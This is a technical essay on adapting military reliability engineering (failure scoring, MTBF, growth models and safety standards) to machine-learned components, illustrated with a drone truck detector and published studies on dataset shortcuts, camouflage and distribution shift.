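Reliability growth programs usually count software and hardware failures together. According to the National Research Council, the common growth models were derived mainly with hardware in mind, but the scoring rules cover all system failures. The panel accepts that the resulting curves may fit the data, although the probabilities behind software failures are quite different from those behind hardware failures. Unless the whole system is software, the panel would prefer that contractors address software reliability separately, during development or, at the latest, in the earliest stages of developmental testing.

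Combining hardware and software failure counts can hide the effect of a change in use. If the drone's hardware fails once every 50 hours and its navigation program once every 40, the drone has an MTBF of about 22 hours at home. Over the Pacific, its MTBF drops to less than 4 hours, even if the hardware fails no more often there. A single curve of reliability against flight hours would show a sharp drop even though the design had not changed.

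*MIL-STD-882E*, the safety standard that the Department of Defense issued in 2012, assesses the risks of hardware and software differently. For hardware, analysts combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability, preferably estimated from data on how often such accidents occur. For software, the standard describes the probability of failure as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. Analysts instead combine severity with how much control the software has over the hardware.

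There are five levels of control. Software at the highest level controls potentially dangerous equipment, and nobody and nothing else can intervene. Software at the second level leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. Software at the third level issues commands that another party must complete and that have redundant safeguards. Software at the fourth level only informs an operator's decisions, and software at the fifth has no bearing on safety. A table converts the level of control and the severity into an index from 1 to 5, which determines how much analysis and testing the software must undergo.

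Suppose a detector selects targets for a weapon that fires with no chance for anyone to intervene, and a mistake could kill someone. The index is 1, so engineers must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If the detector only provides information for an operator's decisions, and avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting on it, the index is 3 and engineers need to analyze only the requirements and architecture. If engineers skip the tasks for index 1, the program manager must either pay for the work or formally seek acceptance of a high risk. The detector's miss rate doesn't affect the index, which is the same whether it misses 5 percent of trucks or 40 percent.

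The refusal to use failure probabilities goes further than the theory requires. Records from other programs are of little use for predicting how a new one will fail, but testers can estimate the failure probability of the current version if they know its operational profile. The paper *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 does recommend probabilistic testing. The standard's caution is easier to defend for rare accidents, because it generally reserves "improbable" for probabilities below one in a million, and demonstrating a rate that low takes far more testing than is practical for most programs.

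The 2012 edition is still the basis of current practice. Its only amendment appears in the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), published that September. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon presentation about the standard, DeLuca and Vega (2024) linked the amendment to the department's plan for reducing civilian harm. They also reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. In May 2026, the Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex (AEDC, 2026) issued local safety rules that still use the amended 882E and its five levels of software control, relabeled A to E.

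### From code to trained networks

The strongest argument for extending reliability methods to learned components is that the case for giving software a failure rate doesn't depend on how the software was produced. A trained network with fixed weights is also a program that gives the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences on some computers. The drone's detector misses a truck in some set of pictures, and nobody can predict which pictures a mission will bring. The detector's failure probability is the share of pictures encountered in use that fall in that set.

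The argument also holds for components whose outputs are partly random, such as chatbots. If q(x) is the probability of failure on input x, the overall failure probability is Σ P(x)·q(x). For ordinary code, q(x) is always 0 or 1.

The detector described earlier finds 95 percent of trucks over desert and 60 percent over snowy forest. If 90 percent of the trucks it encounters are in the desert and 10 percent in the forest, it will miss 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 8.5 percent of them. With an even split it will miss 22.5 percent. To make these estimates, testers need to keep the network unchanged, choose test pictures that represent the intended use, and know from another source where the trucks were. They don't need to know why the detector misses trucks or what the failing pictures have in common.

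Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, apply the definition of software reliability to AI in much this way. They suggest measuring exposure by the number of times a system calls the algorithm or, for a self-driving car, by miles driven. They also use the training data to help define the operating environment, so an object missing from those data lies outside the environment the system was meant for.

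That last step could make a detector look better than it is. If the training photographs contained no snow, excluding snow from the operational profile would cut the drone's estimated miss rate from 8.5 to 5 percent, but the drone wouldn't find any more trucks. The profile should describe where people will use the drone, regardless of which pictures its developers collected. Whether a gap in the training data counts as a fault doesn't affect the estimate.

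Besides a failure rate, the Goel-Okumoto model requires a finite number of separate faults. In the navigation program, an engineer can count the faults because three lines of code account for three failing regions. The detector's misses may be scattered among countless combinations of light, angle and background, with no natural way to divide them into faults, in which case it is unclear what the number a would refer to. The Musa-Okumoto model does not assume a fixed total, but it still requires each round of correction to lower the failure intensity on average.

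Measurements of the code offer little help here, because two detectors with identical code can have very different failure rates.

Reliability growth also depends on repairs being local, so that fixing one fault doesn't change behavior elsewhere. An engineer who corrects the due-north calculation can read the code and see that legs across the 180-degree line will behave as before, so the gain from one fix adds to the gains from others. Retraining a network doesn't guarantee that its other behavior will stay the same. If new snow pictures raise detection over the forest from 60 to 80 percent but lower it over the desert from 95 to 92 percent, the drone's overall miss rate rises from 8.5 to 9.2 percent.

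## Faults and performance limitations in learned components

A drone's detector can miss a truck because something in the drone is broken, or because the scene is beyond what the detector can handle even when every part works as designed. Car manufacturers face the same two possibilities in vehicles that brake or steer by camera and radar, and have a separate safety standard for each.

### How the road-vehicle standards divide the problem

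The older standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 26262, covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It assumes that the intended functions are safe and addresses departures from them, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system has none of these faults. ISO lists as causes a function's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly and its lack of robustness to changes in sensor input, and adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

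The standard calls the source of such a hazard a functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for. For example, a car may be unable to handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omitted it. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor. Either kind causes a hazard only under a triggering condition, which is a particular circumstance on the road. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the performance insufficiency is the system's low accuracy in telling the two apart.

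The standard applies only to road vehicles, but the same distinction between faults and performance limitations holds for drones. The standard also covers only insufficiencies that could contribute to harm, whereas reliability engineers count failing to detect a truck as a failure whether or not anyone gets hurt. Its wording may change, as ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

### One symptom, three causes

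Suppose that the drone flies over a truck on three different days and reports nothing each time.

On Monday, a drone's camera fails and the picture goes black, so a technician replaces the camera. On Tuesday, the drone has a bug that a software update introduced in the code that resizes each picture for the network. Trucks appear at half the size they had in the training photographs, and the network misses many of them until a programmer corrects the code. On Wednesday, nothing in the drone is broken, but the truck is under a kind of camouflage netting that appears in none of the training photographs.

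The dead camera and the resizing bug are faults, which ISO 26262 would cover in a car. ISO 21448 would cover the failure to detect the truck under the netting. If the buyer asked only for a detector that finds vehicles in the open, the specification was insufficient for a war in which vehicles are camouflaged. If the request included camouflaged vehicles, the detector has a performance limitation.

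The detector reports nothing in all of these cases, so the operator can't tell them apart, except perhaps by the black picture. Engineers can distinguish the bug from the netting by running the drone's software on stored photographs in which the detector used to find the trucks. If it now misses them, something in the software has gotten worse. If it still finds them and the camera passes its checks, the cause is in the scene.

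### Why an unfamiliar scene causes an error

Training adjusts the weights until the network's output fits the examples. If two sets of weights fit the examples equally well, the loss does not distinguish between them, even if they behave very differently on other inputs.

A detector with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose that it measures two things in each patch of a picture: how truck-like the outline is, x₁, and how dark a shadow lies beside it, x₂. Its score for the patch is

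score = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 4

The training photographs were all taken in a desert in bright sun. Every truck in them has an outline value of 1 and a shadow value of 2, and every patch of empty ground has 0 for both. The table lists the scores for three pairs of weights.

| Patch | w₁ = 8, w₂ = 0 | w₁ = 0, w₂ = 4 | w₁ = 1.6, w₂ = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in sun (training) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
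| Empty ground (training) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Truck under cloud, no shadow | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Boulder in sun, no truck outline | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

All three detectors have the same training loss and would score the same on more pictures of the sunny desert. In cloudy weather, only the detector that uses the outline finds the truck. The other two miss it, and on sunny days they report boulders as trucks.

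Training from scratch leads to the third pair of weights. With the usual loss for this kind of score, ∂L/∂w = (score − label)·x, where the label is 1 for a truck and 0 for empty ground. Each truck photograph therefore raises a weight in proportion to the measurement it multiplies. If both weights start at zero, w₂ stays twice w₁ throughout training, because the shadow value is twice the outline value. By the end, the shadow contributes 6.4 to s for a sunny truck and the outline contributes 1.6. The shadow is the stronger signal in these photographs, and the training set has no cloudy photographs to correct the reliance on it.

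The score doesn't necessarily fall when the detector is wrong, because the formula has no term for how closely a patch resembles the training data. A boulder with a shadow value of 4, darker than anything in the photographs, scores 0.9998, higher than any real truck in training. The truck under cloud scores 0.08, which would normally mean that there is almost certainly no truck. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but Hong and colleagues still list detecting such inputs among the research challenges of AI reliability.

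### The same pattern in real networks

Large networks also pick up whatever cues the training pictures offer. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested this on MSTAR, a public collection of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) pictures of ten military vehicles. Researchers have used MSTAR to measure progress in radar target recognition for more than 25 years. Shaya blacked out the middle of every picture, including the whole vehicle, and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that was left. The network still identified the vehicle correctly in 73 percent of test pictures, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Other researchers had found in 2004 and 2005 that the ground around each vehicle revealed its identity.

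*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a newer collection of pictures showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in three cluttered scenes (a city, a factory and woodland) and two open ones (sandstone and bare soil). Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small, a standard image-recognition network, on the open scenes and tested it on about 78,000 pictures from the cluttered ones. The network was right on 96.8 percent of held-out pictures from the open scenes, but only 22.8 percent of pictures from the cluttered scenes.

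To find out how much the background contributed, Shaya trained the network again with the vehicles blacked out. It was right 75.6 percent of the time in the training scenes and 6.9 percent in the new ones. A network trained and tested with the background blacked out instead reached 30.8 percent in the new scenes, 8 points higher than the network that used the full images. The background therefore raised accuracy in the training scenes and lowered it elsewhere, as the shadow did in the two-weight detector.

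Shaya's results also show that networks with nearly equal scores on familiar scenes can perform very differently on new ones. When the training and test pictures came from the same scenes, ConvNeXt scored 90.8 percent and SARATR-X, a network that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images, scored 91.3 percent. When the scene changed, ConvNeXt scored 22.8 percent and SARATR-X 16.8 percent. The dataset's official benchmark puts them in the opposite order, with 16.5 percent for ConvNeXt and 19.5 percent for SARATR-X. The scores on familiar scenes gave no reliable basis for predicting either ranking, and the reversal shows that the details of training matter at least as much as the choice of network.

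### Where root-cause analysis ends

In the truck program, engineers traced a failure to the sharp corner of a bracket and could eliminate that corner without changing the rest of the truck.

An engineer can trace the error of reporting the boulder as a truck to w₂, the weight on shadows, but w₂ isn't defective. If the engineer sets it to zero and leaves w₁ at 1.6, the boulder disappears from the screen, but so does every truck in the desert, because the trucks' scores fall from 0.98 to 0.08. A network with millions of weights usually has no single weight for shadows, because each weight takes part in recognizing many things.

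The fault can't be traced to a particular photograph either. Every truck photograph increased w₂ slightly and is correctly labelled, and removing any one of the 50,000 would hardly change the result. The detector relies on shadows because trucks and shadows occurred together in all the photographs, which is a property of the whole collection. The engineer's report can therefore only conclude something like "the training data contain no trucks without shadows". This leaves open how many cloudy pictures to add, where to get them, and whether changing the network would work better.

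Even a correct diagnosis may explain only a small part of the problem. ATRNet-STAR suggested that the background caused the drop in accuracy on new scenes, and Shaya's experiment confirmed that it contributed. But removing the background reduced the share of wrong answers only from 77.2 to 69.2 percent, so about nine-tenths of the errors remained. In the truck program, by contrast, the new bracket eliminated four-fifths of the bracket failures.

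The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they are sensitive to small changes in the input and their output depends in complex ways on the training data. It warns that these factors, along with rapid configuration changes, make it hard to generalize from particular tests.

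### Measured drops under changed conditions

The effect of a change in viewing angle is easier to measure than the effect of a change of scene, because the size of the change can be given in degrees. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken at one or more depression angles (how steeply the radar points down) and tested them at others. Each network trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, regardless of the number of angles. Networks were right 83 to 89 percent of the time at angles they had trained on. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

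*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, attributes this sensitivity to the fact that even a fairly small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly. Spreading the same number of training pictures over more angles didn't help in Shaya's tests. At a 15-degree gap, accuracy was 57.9 percent with one training angle and 56.3 percent with three. More pictures at every angle might have helped, but Shaya didn't test this.

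Camouflage has a comparable effect on ordinary cameras. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on seven of those types, using 190 photographs of bare vehicles and 303 of camouflaged ones. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector names vehicles correctly and draws their boxes in the right place. The score fell from 86.6 on bare vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. By type of camouflage, it was 54.1 for foliage, 60.4 for netting and 75.4 for multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the vehicle's surface but leaves its shape mostly visible.

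This was a small test of one detector on photographs from the web, but the overall drop of 30 points is far larger than the variation of about 2 points between training runs. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, so the detector mainly had difficulty telling similar types apart. A drone looking down from a distance would also have difficulty detecting the vehicle at all.

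Detectors can score misleadingly well on public test images, since developers may have used those images in training. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, avoided this by using new footage that only members of a European defense project could access. The 3,316 frames came from 80 videos filmed in France and in snowy Norway, and showed tanks, armored vehicles, civilian cars and people. They tested eight families of detectors trained mostly on everyday photographs. The best came close to an average precision of 30 percent, although it only had to distinguish people from vehicles. Many of the targets were small or partly hidden, so it is unclear how many of the errors were due to the detectors' unfamiliarity with this kind of footage. The researchers concluded that training on military data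 is still crucial.

In an older case, from 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time but gave its confidence as 90 percent, according to Military Times. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the original Defense One article, reports that the task had changed. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor pointed at the ground at an angle, then several missiles using a different sensor pointed almost straight down. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called the program "confidently wrong" and was more worried by its confidence than by its errors.

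The 90 percent figure was the program's own estimate, though people sometimes retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90 to 25 percent. Simpson said the program had performed well in the original conditions but gave no accuracy figure for them. He also didn't give the number of test images, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. The case therefore illustrates well how confidence can stay high when accuracy is low, but it is a poor measure of how much any one change reduces accuracy.

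### Why war produces unfamiliar inputs

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, treats it as certain that fielded AI models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. A self-driving car company can return to the same streets to collect more images, but an army may have to fight in a country where it has never flown a drone, against equipment it has seen only in parades.

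Suitable images are also hard to get in advance. Defense One points out that photographs of pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to collect than photographs of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. The military may have many overhead images of a target but almost none from other angles. Similarly, Stein and colleagues found photographs of camouflaged vehicles for only 7 of their 15 vehicle types, and of multi-spectral camouflage for only 4.

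Above all, the enemy can influence what the camera sees. An enemy who learns that netting defeats the detector can put netting on more trucks, whereas a road does not get rougher when an engineer strengthens a bracket. Suppose that the detector finds 95 percent of trucks in the open and 50 percent of those under netting. If 10 percent of the trucks have netting, the detector misses 9.5 percent of all trucks. If the enemy extends the netting to 80 percent of the trucks, the miss rate rises to 41 percent, even though the detector itself has not changed.

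The developers then collect pictures of netting and retrain until the detector finds 90 percent of the trucks under it. The overall miss rate drops to 9 percent. But if the enemy replaces the netting with cut branches, and the detector finds only half of the trucks under those, the miss rate returns to 41 percent. The developers closed a gap, but the detector is no more reliable in use than before they started. In conventional software terms, the enemy has moved the operational profile toward the failing regions.

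An enemy with a copy of the detector, or a similar one, can do better than trial and error. In one test in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), camouflage designed to defeat detectors cut the average precision of a widely used one from 99.5 to 38.2 percent. The test used edited images, and paint on a real vehicle in changing light might work less well. Decoys exploit the opposite error, false detection. An inflatable truck with the right outline and shadow should get a high score because the detector measures those features.

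Road-safety engineers have less need to plan for deliberate interference, because other drivers rarely try to make a car's camera fail. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and a different standard covers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. A defense program that borrows the term "triggering condition" therefore has to add that an enemy looks for these conditions and causes some of them.

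### Ordinary faults in learned systems

Learned components also have many faults that a conventional engineer would recognize, such as the resizing bug. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sorts the failures of AI systems into four levels: technical components, the loop in which a system acts and checks its results, the conduct of AI agents, and networks of systems and their governance. The component level includes changed data formats, slow responses and broken connections to other software, as well as wrong predictions and poorly calibrated confidence. Engineers can trace many of these problems to a particular program or setting and fix them there.

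Pan and colleagues then apply failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list each way a system can fail, its causes, how to detect it and what might prevent it. The causes they list include missing data, wrong labels, conditions that differ from the training data, and "shortcut learning", the reliance on shadows or backgrounds described above. Hong and colleagues' shorter list of typical causes of software failures in AI includes prediction errors, poor data, biased models and deliberate attacks. Neither list separates faults from performance limitations, so a broken data format and an unfamiliar landscape can appear in the same table.

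Wrong labels are close to the border between faults and performance limitations. Suppose the people who drew boxes on the 50,000 photographs missed the trucks under netting in 200 of them. Training would then have taught the detector to ignore trucks under netting. Each wrong label is a discrete defect with an obvious correction, because anyone who examines the photograph can see the mistake and draw the missing box. But correcting the labels doesn't change the detector until someone retrains it, and nobody can tell from a single label how much correcting it will help.

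If the collection contained no pictures of netting, a reviewer could examine every photograph, check its label against the truth, and find nothing wrong. To find the gap, someone would have to forecast where troops will use the drone and compare the collection with those places.

Other failures involve no broken component and no unfamiliar input. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each step looks reasonable in isolation, and the error arises from how the steps combine.

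### Is a gap in the training data a fault?

Some engineers would call a performance limitation in a learned component a fault. Simpson blamed the Air Force program's errors on people who had "fed it the wrong training data", which sounds like a correctable mistake. Pan and colleagues apply the vocabulary of reliability growth to AI and count retraining as a repair. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but covers them in a separate standard because they call for different measures.

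Stein and colleagues provide good evidence for this view. They used an image-editing program to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs and retrained the detector. Its score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, and on foliage alone from 54.1 to 74.2, with no loss on bare vehicles. They identified a gap, filled it and confirmed the improvement with a new test, much as the engineers did with the bracket.

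So a gap can be a fault in the sense that engineers can find and correct it. For growth models, the name matters less than whether the gaps are limited in number and whether engineers can close each one without reopening others.

The number of gaps in a dataset depends on how finely the conditions it should cover are divided. Ten kinds of terrain, five of weather, six of lighting, eight of camouflage and twelve viewing angles make 28,800 combinations, so a dataset of 50,000 photographs would average fewer than two for each. Using 24 viewing angles instead of 12 would double the number of combinations. Even datasets designed for variety leave many conditions out. ATRNet-STAR took a year and a half to produce, and most of its radar images were collected at night, in light winds and without rain.

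This arithmetic exaggerates the difficulty, because a network doesn't need a picture of every combination. Shaya's network was right 72 percent of the time at 30 degrees after training only at 45 degrees. Some conditions are also more common than others, and if a few account for most missions, closing the gaps there will remove most failures. A detector may therefore improve quickly at first, as hardware does. But the number of gaps isn't fixed, and an enemy can create more. Manufacturers following ISO 21448 don't assume that a list of dangerous situations will ever be complete, and they evaluate the remaining risk from unknown scenarios as well as known ones.

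The evidence that gaps interact is more troubling for growth models. In another of Shaya's experiments, networks trained only on pictures taken at a 15-degree depression angle were tested on pictures taken at 60 degrees, and their accuracy was 22.4 percent. Shaya then added 60-degree training pictures for 30 of the 40 vehicle types, while keeping the total number of pictures per type the same. Accuracy on the other 10 types fell to 9.0 percent. The networks assigned 89.5 percent of the pictures of these vehicles to one of the 30 types, compared with the 75 percent expected from random guessing. Shaya suggests that the networks had learned to treat the appearance of a 60-degree picture as a sign that the vehicle was one of those 30 types. When the angles were only 15 degrees apart, accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0 to 68.6 percent.

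Liezenga and colleagues also found that training their detectors further on civilian drone pictures made them better at finding targets from the air but worse at finding them from the ground. Stein and colleagues adapted a version of their method to real examples, which raised the score on multi-spectral camouflage to 79.8, but this version scored only 62.9 on foliage, compared with 74.2 for the simpler version. The steady results on bare vehicles show that these losses are not inevitable, but engineers have to test for them every time.

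Treating a gap as a performance limitation also allows remedies that leave the gap open. ISO's measures include restricting what a function may do and handing control to a person. For radar, Shaya proposes sending a picture to an analyst whenever its angle is too far from the nearest training angle for a candidate vehicle. This requires no retraining, because the aircraft already records the angle. The drone has no comparable instrument for detecting a new kind of netting.

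## Mean time between failures when the component is learned

Mean time between failures (MTBF) depends on what testers agree to call a failure. An overheated engine that stops a truck is clearly a failure. But an object detector may miss a truck in one image and find it again in the next. Depending on how testers count that miss, the same detector can have an MTBF of a few seconds or one longer than the age of the universe.

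### How a program decides what counts

A defense program puts its rules for counting failures in a document called the failure definitions and scoring criteria. The U.S. Navy (2023) lists this among the main activities of a reliability program, along with failure reporting and growth curves. During the test, the crew files a report on every incident. Representatives of the program office, the test organization and the future users then usually hold a scoring conference to review the reports and categorize each incident.

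*System Failure Definition/Scoring Criteria*, an appendix to a military specification, has categories for no-test, scheduled and unscheduled maintenance, system failure and tactical mission failure. Under another specification, *MIL-C-45978A (AR)*, scorers work through a series of questions. They don't count scheduled parts replacements as failures, or malfunctions caused by abuse, an accident, "unrealistic operating conditions" or ignoring the manual.

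Suppose a reconnaissance drone flies for 600 hours and its crew files 30 incident reports. The scorers exclude 5 caused by the test range's equipment and classify 13 as maintenance. The other 12 are system failures, 4 of which ended a mission. The mean time between failures is therefore 50 hours, and the mean time between operational mission failures is 150 hours. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), defense tests concentrate on the more serious failures, and programs often state their requirements as a mean time between operational mission failures, critical failures or system aborts.

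With only four mission failures, the mean time between them rises from 150 to 200 hours if the scorers reclassify one as maintenance. Unclear definitions also caused trouble before machine learning. The National Research Council notes that DOT&E listed poorly defined reliability requirements among the causes of reliability problems in 2007.

The exclusion for unrealistic conditions could hide many of a learned component's failures. A developer who trained a detector on desert photographs might persuade the scorers that a snowy forest is an unrealistic place to test it.

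### A broken camera and a missed truck

The scoring conference may never consider a missed truck, because defense testers evaluate reliability and mission performance separately. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers reliability under suitability and a unit's ability to carry out its missions under effectiveness. The department's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) also puts failure reporting and the reliability growth strategy under suitability.

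Under this division, a broken camera counts against reliability. If the camera works and the detector still misses the truck, testers would usually treat the miss as a performance shortfall. The guidance doesn't state this as a rule for learned components. It lists aspects of AI-enabled systems under both headings and refers testers to the Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems (2024). The manual, which doesn't yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, calls for measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. It treats accuracy as evidence about both effectiveness and suitability, so a program still has to decide whether a miss is a reliability failure.

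There are precedents for counting poor performance as a failure. The military specification *MIL-D-70789A (AR)* includes "degradation of performance below designated levels" in its definition of failure. The National Research Council gives the example of a cruise missile whose overall reliability combines its reliability in flight with the probability that it recognizes its target.

The separation is useful for logistics, because planners use reliability figures to decide how many spare parts and mechanics a unit needs, and missed trucks don't affect either. But if the detector's errors never enter the reliability count, the growth curve contains no information about the detector. Suppose the drone has an MTBF of 50 hours and, during its 600 hours, passes 2,400 trucks and misses 204 of them, or 8.5 percent. If it flew only over snowy forest and missed 960, its MTBF would still be 50 hours.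 The engineers who investigate reliability failures would have no reason to find out why the drone missed the trucks or whether a new version of the detector had helped. Testers might report the misses under effectiveness, but a late operational test leaves little time to correct them.

Adding the misses to the other failures creates a different problem. The drone then has 216 failures in 600 hours and an MTBF of 2.8 hours. If the engineers halve the hardware failures from 12 to 6, the MTBF rises only to 2.9 hours, so a major improvement barely shows on the curve. Counting failures separately for the detector and the rest of the drone avoids both problems, and analysts can still combine the counts to estimate the chance of a successful mission.

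### Thirty pictures a second

A program that counts misses has to define what counts as one miss. Suppose the drone circles a truck and takes 30 pictures a second, and the detector misses the truck in 1 percent of them. If each of those misses is a failure, the detector fails 0.3 times a second on average, or once every 3.3 seconds. The operator would hardly notice an isolated miss, since the box around the truck would disappear for only a thirtieth of a second.

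The scorers might therefore count a failure only when the detector misses the truck in 60 consecutive pictures, which takes two seconds. If errors in different pictures were independent, the chance of missing any particular 60 in a row would be 0.01^60, or 10^(−120), and the average wait for such a failure would be about 10^111 years.

Neither figure describes the detector properly. Consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so the network tends to give them nearly identical scores. A branch that hides part of the truck in one picture probably hides it in the next one too, so the misses come in runs.

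In a simple model, the chance of missing the next picture is the same after every miss, and runs of misses last L pictures on average. Since the detector misses 1 percent of all pictures, a run starts once every 100L pictures on average. The share of runs that reach 60 pictures is (1 − 1/L)^59.

| Average run of misses | A run starts every | Share of runs reaching 60 pictures | Time between two-second failures |
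|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 3.4 seconds | practically zero | 10^111 years |
| 5 pictures | 17 seconds | 0.0002% | 101 days |
| 10 pictures | 33 seconds | 0.2% | 4.6 hours |
| 30 pictures | 100 seconds | 14% | 12 minutes |
| 150 pictures | 500 seconds | 67% | 12 minutes |

The detector misses 1 percent of the pictures in every row, so accuracy per picture isn't enough to estimate how often the operator loses sight of the truck for two seconds. Testers also have to record how long the misses last. The time between failures doesn't fully capture this, because it is the same in the last two rows even though the runs of misses in the last row are five times as long on average.

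Hardware scoring avoids much of this difficulty because a repair separates one failure from the next. According to the National Research Council, standard defense analyses assume that each repair leaves the system as good as new and that the times between failures are independent. A truck with a burnt-out alternator, for example, gets a new one before it returns to the course. But nobody repairs the detector between pictures, and whatever caused the first miss is still in front of the camera and can cause another. Pan and colleagues list this kind of dependence among the main statistical challenges in field records of AI systems.

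The two-second limit is also arbitrary unless it reflects something the operator needs. If the drone usually passes a truck in ten seconds, the scorers could treat the whole pass as one encounter and count a failure when the detector doesn't report the truck in time for the operator to act. The 300 pictures then make up a single trial, and it no longer matters how the errors cluster within them.

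### Hours, images or encounters

An hour of driving adds wear to a truck even if nothing else happens. An hour of flying over empty desert gives the detector no chance to miss a truck, while an hour over a supply route may give it dozens. If the drone encounters d trucks an hour and misses each with probability p, its mean time between misses is

MTBF = 1/(d·p)

If a drone's detector misses 8.5 percent of trucks, its mean time between failures is 5.9 hours when the drone encounters 2 trucks an hour, but only 35 minutes when it encounters 20. The detector is equally good in both cases. The probability of failure per demand (here, per truck encountered) measures the detector's quality independently of how busy the road is.

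Defense testers already use this kind of measure for missiles, bombs and other systems that work only once. They record each trial as a success or a failure and estimate the probability of success. It can also be combined with an MTBF, as in the cruise missile example. If the drone's hardware fails at a constant rate and misses are independent, the chance that it completes a flight of t hours and finds all n trucks on its route is

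exp(−t/MTBF)·(1 − p)^n

For a four-hour flight past three trucks, with a hardware MTBF of 50 hours and a miss probability of 8.5 percent per truck, the probability of no hardware failure and no missed truck is 0.92 × 0.77, or about 71 percent. Most of the risk comes from the detector, which the 50-hour MTBF does not include.

False alarms need a different measure of exposure, such as hours or square miles searched, because they can occur when there is no truck. Suppose the detector finds 90 percent of trucks, which is its recall, and produces three false alarms an hour. If there are 20 trucks an hour, it correctly reports 18 on average, and 86 percent of its reports are right. If there are only 2, it correctly reports 1.8 on average, and 38 percent of its reports are right. The share of reports that are right is the detector's precision, and it depends on how common trucks are, even when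 the detector and its false alarm rate stay the same.

For other learned components, Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in miles, hours spent on tasks, or calls to software tools. They also point out that organizations rarely record exposure, and that a count of failures without it isn't a rate. Ten errors from a maintenance assistant could be good or bad, depending on whether mechanics asked it a million questions or a hundred. Hours still work well for components in constant demand, such as a learned controller that keeps an aircraft level.

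### The mix of familiar and unfamiliar conditions

A measure that suits the component doesn't remove the effect of operating conditions. Suppose a learned system steers an unmanned truck. It fails 0.005 times an hour on terrain like that in its training data and 0.1 times an hour on unfamiliar terrain. If it spends a share u of its hours on unfamiliar terrain, its average failure rate is

0.005·(1 − u) + 0.1·u

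The model's MTBF is 200 hours when it operates only on familiar terrain. When 10 percent of its operating hours are on unfamiliar terrain, the same model fails at a rate of 0.0145 per hour, which gives an MTBF of about 69 hours. Unfamiliar terrain then causes 69 percent of the failures. When half of the operating hours are on unfamiliar terrain, the MTBF is about 19 hours.

Averaging the two MTBFs, 200 and 10 hours, instead of the two failure rates would give 181 hours for the case with 10 percent unfamiliar terrain. This is far too high, because most failures occur in a small share of the hours.

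Defense programs take their mix of conditions from the operational mode summary and mission profile, a document in which planners estimate how often each type of operation will occur. The National Research Council's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2015) explains that a reliability requirement is typically an average over this mix. If the profile assumes 10 percent unfamiliar terrain, the unmanned truck meets a requirement of 60 hours, but it could still fail every 19 hours in the next war if more of the terrain is unfamiliar.

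The average can mislead commanders even if the profile is right. According to DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning Guidance*, the usual conversion from MTBF to mission success is useful when a constant failure rate is a reasonable assumption. At an MTBF of 69 hours, that conversion gives the unmanned truck an 89 percent chance of success on an eight-hour mission. But if each mission stays on one kind of terrain, the chance is 96 percent on familiar terrain and 45 percent on unfamiliar terrain. The National Research Council criticizes the common practice of reporting only pooled results and recommends separate estimates when failure probabilities differ between conditions.

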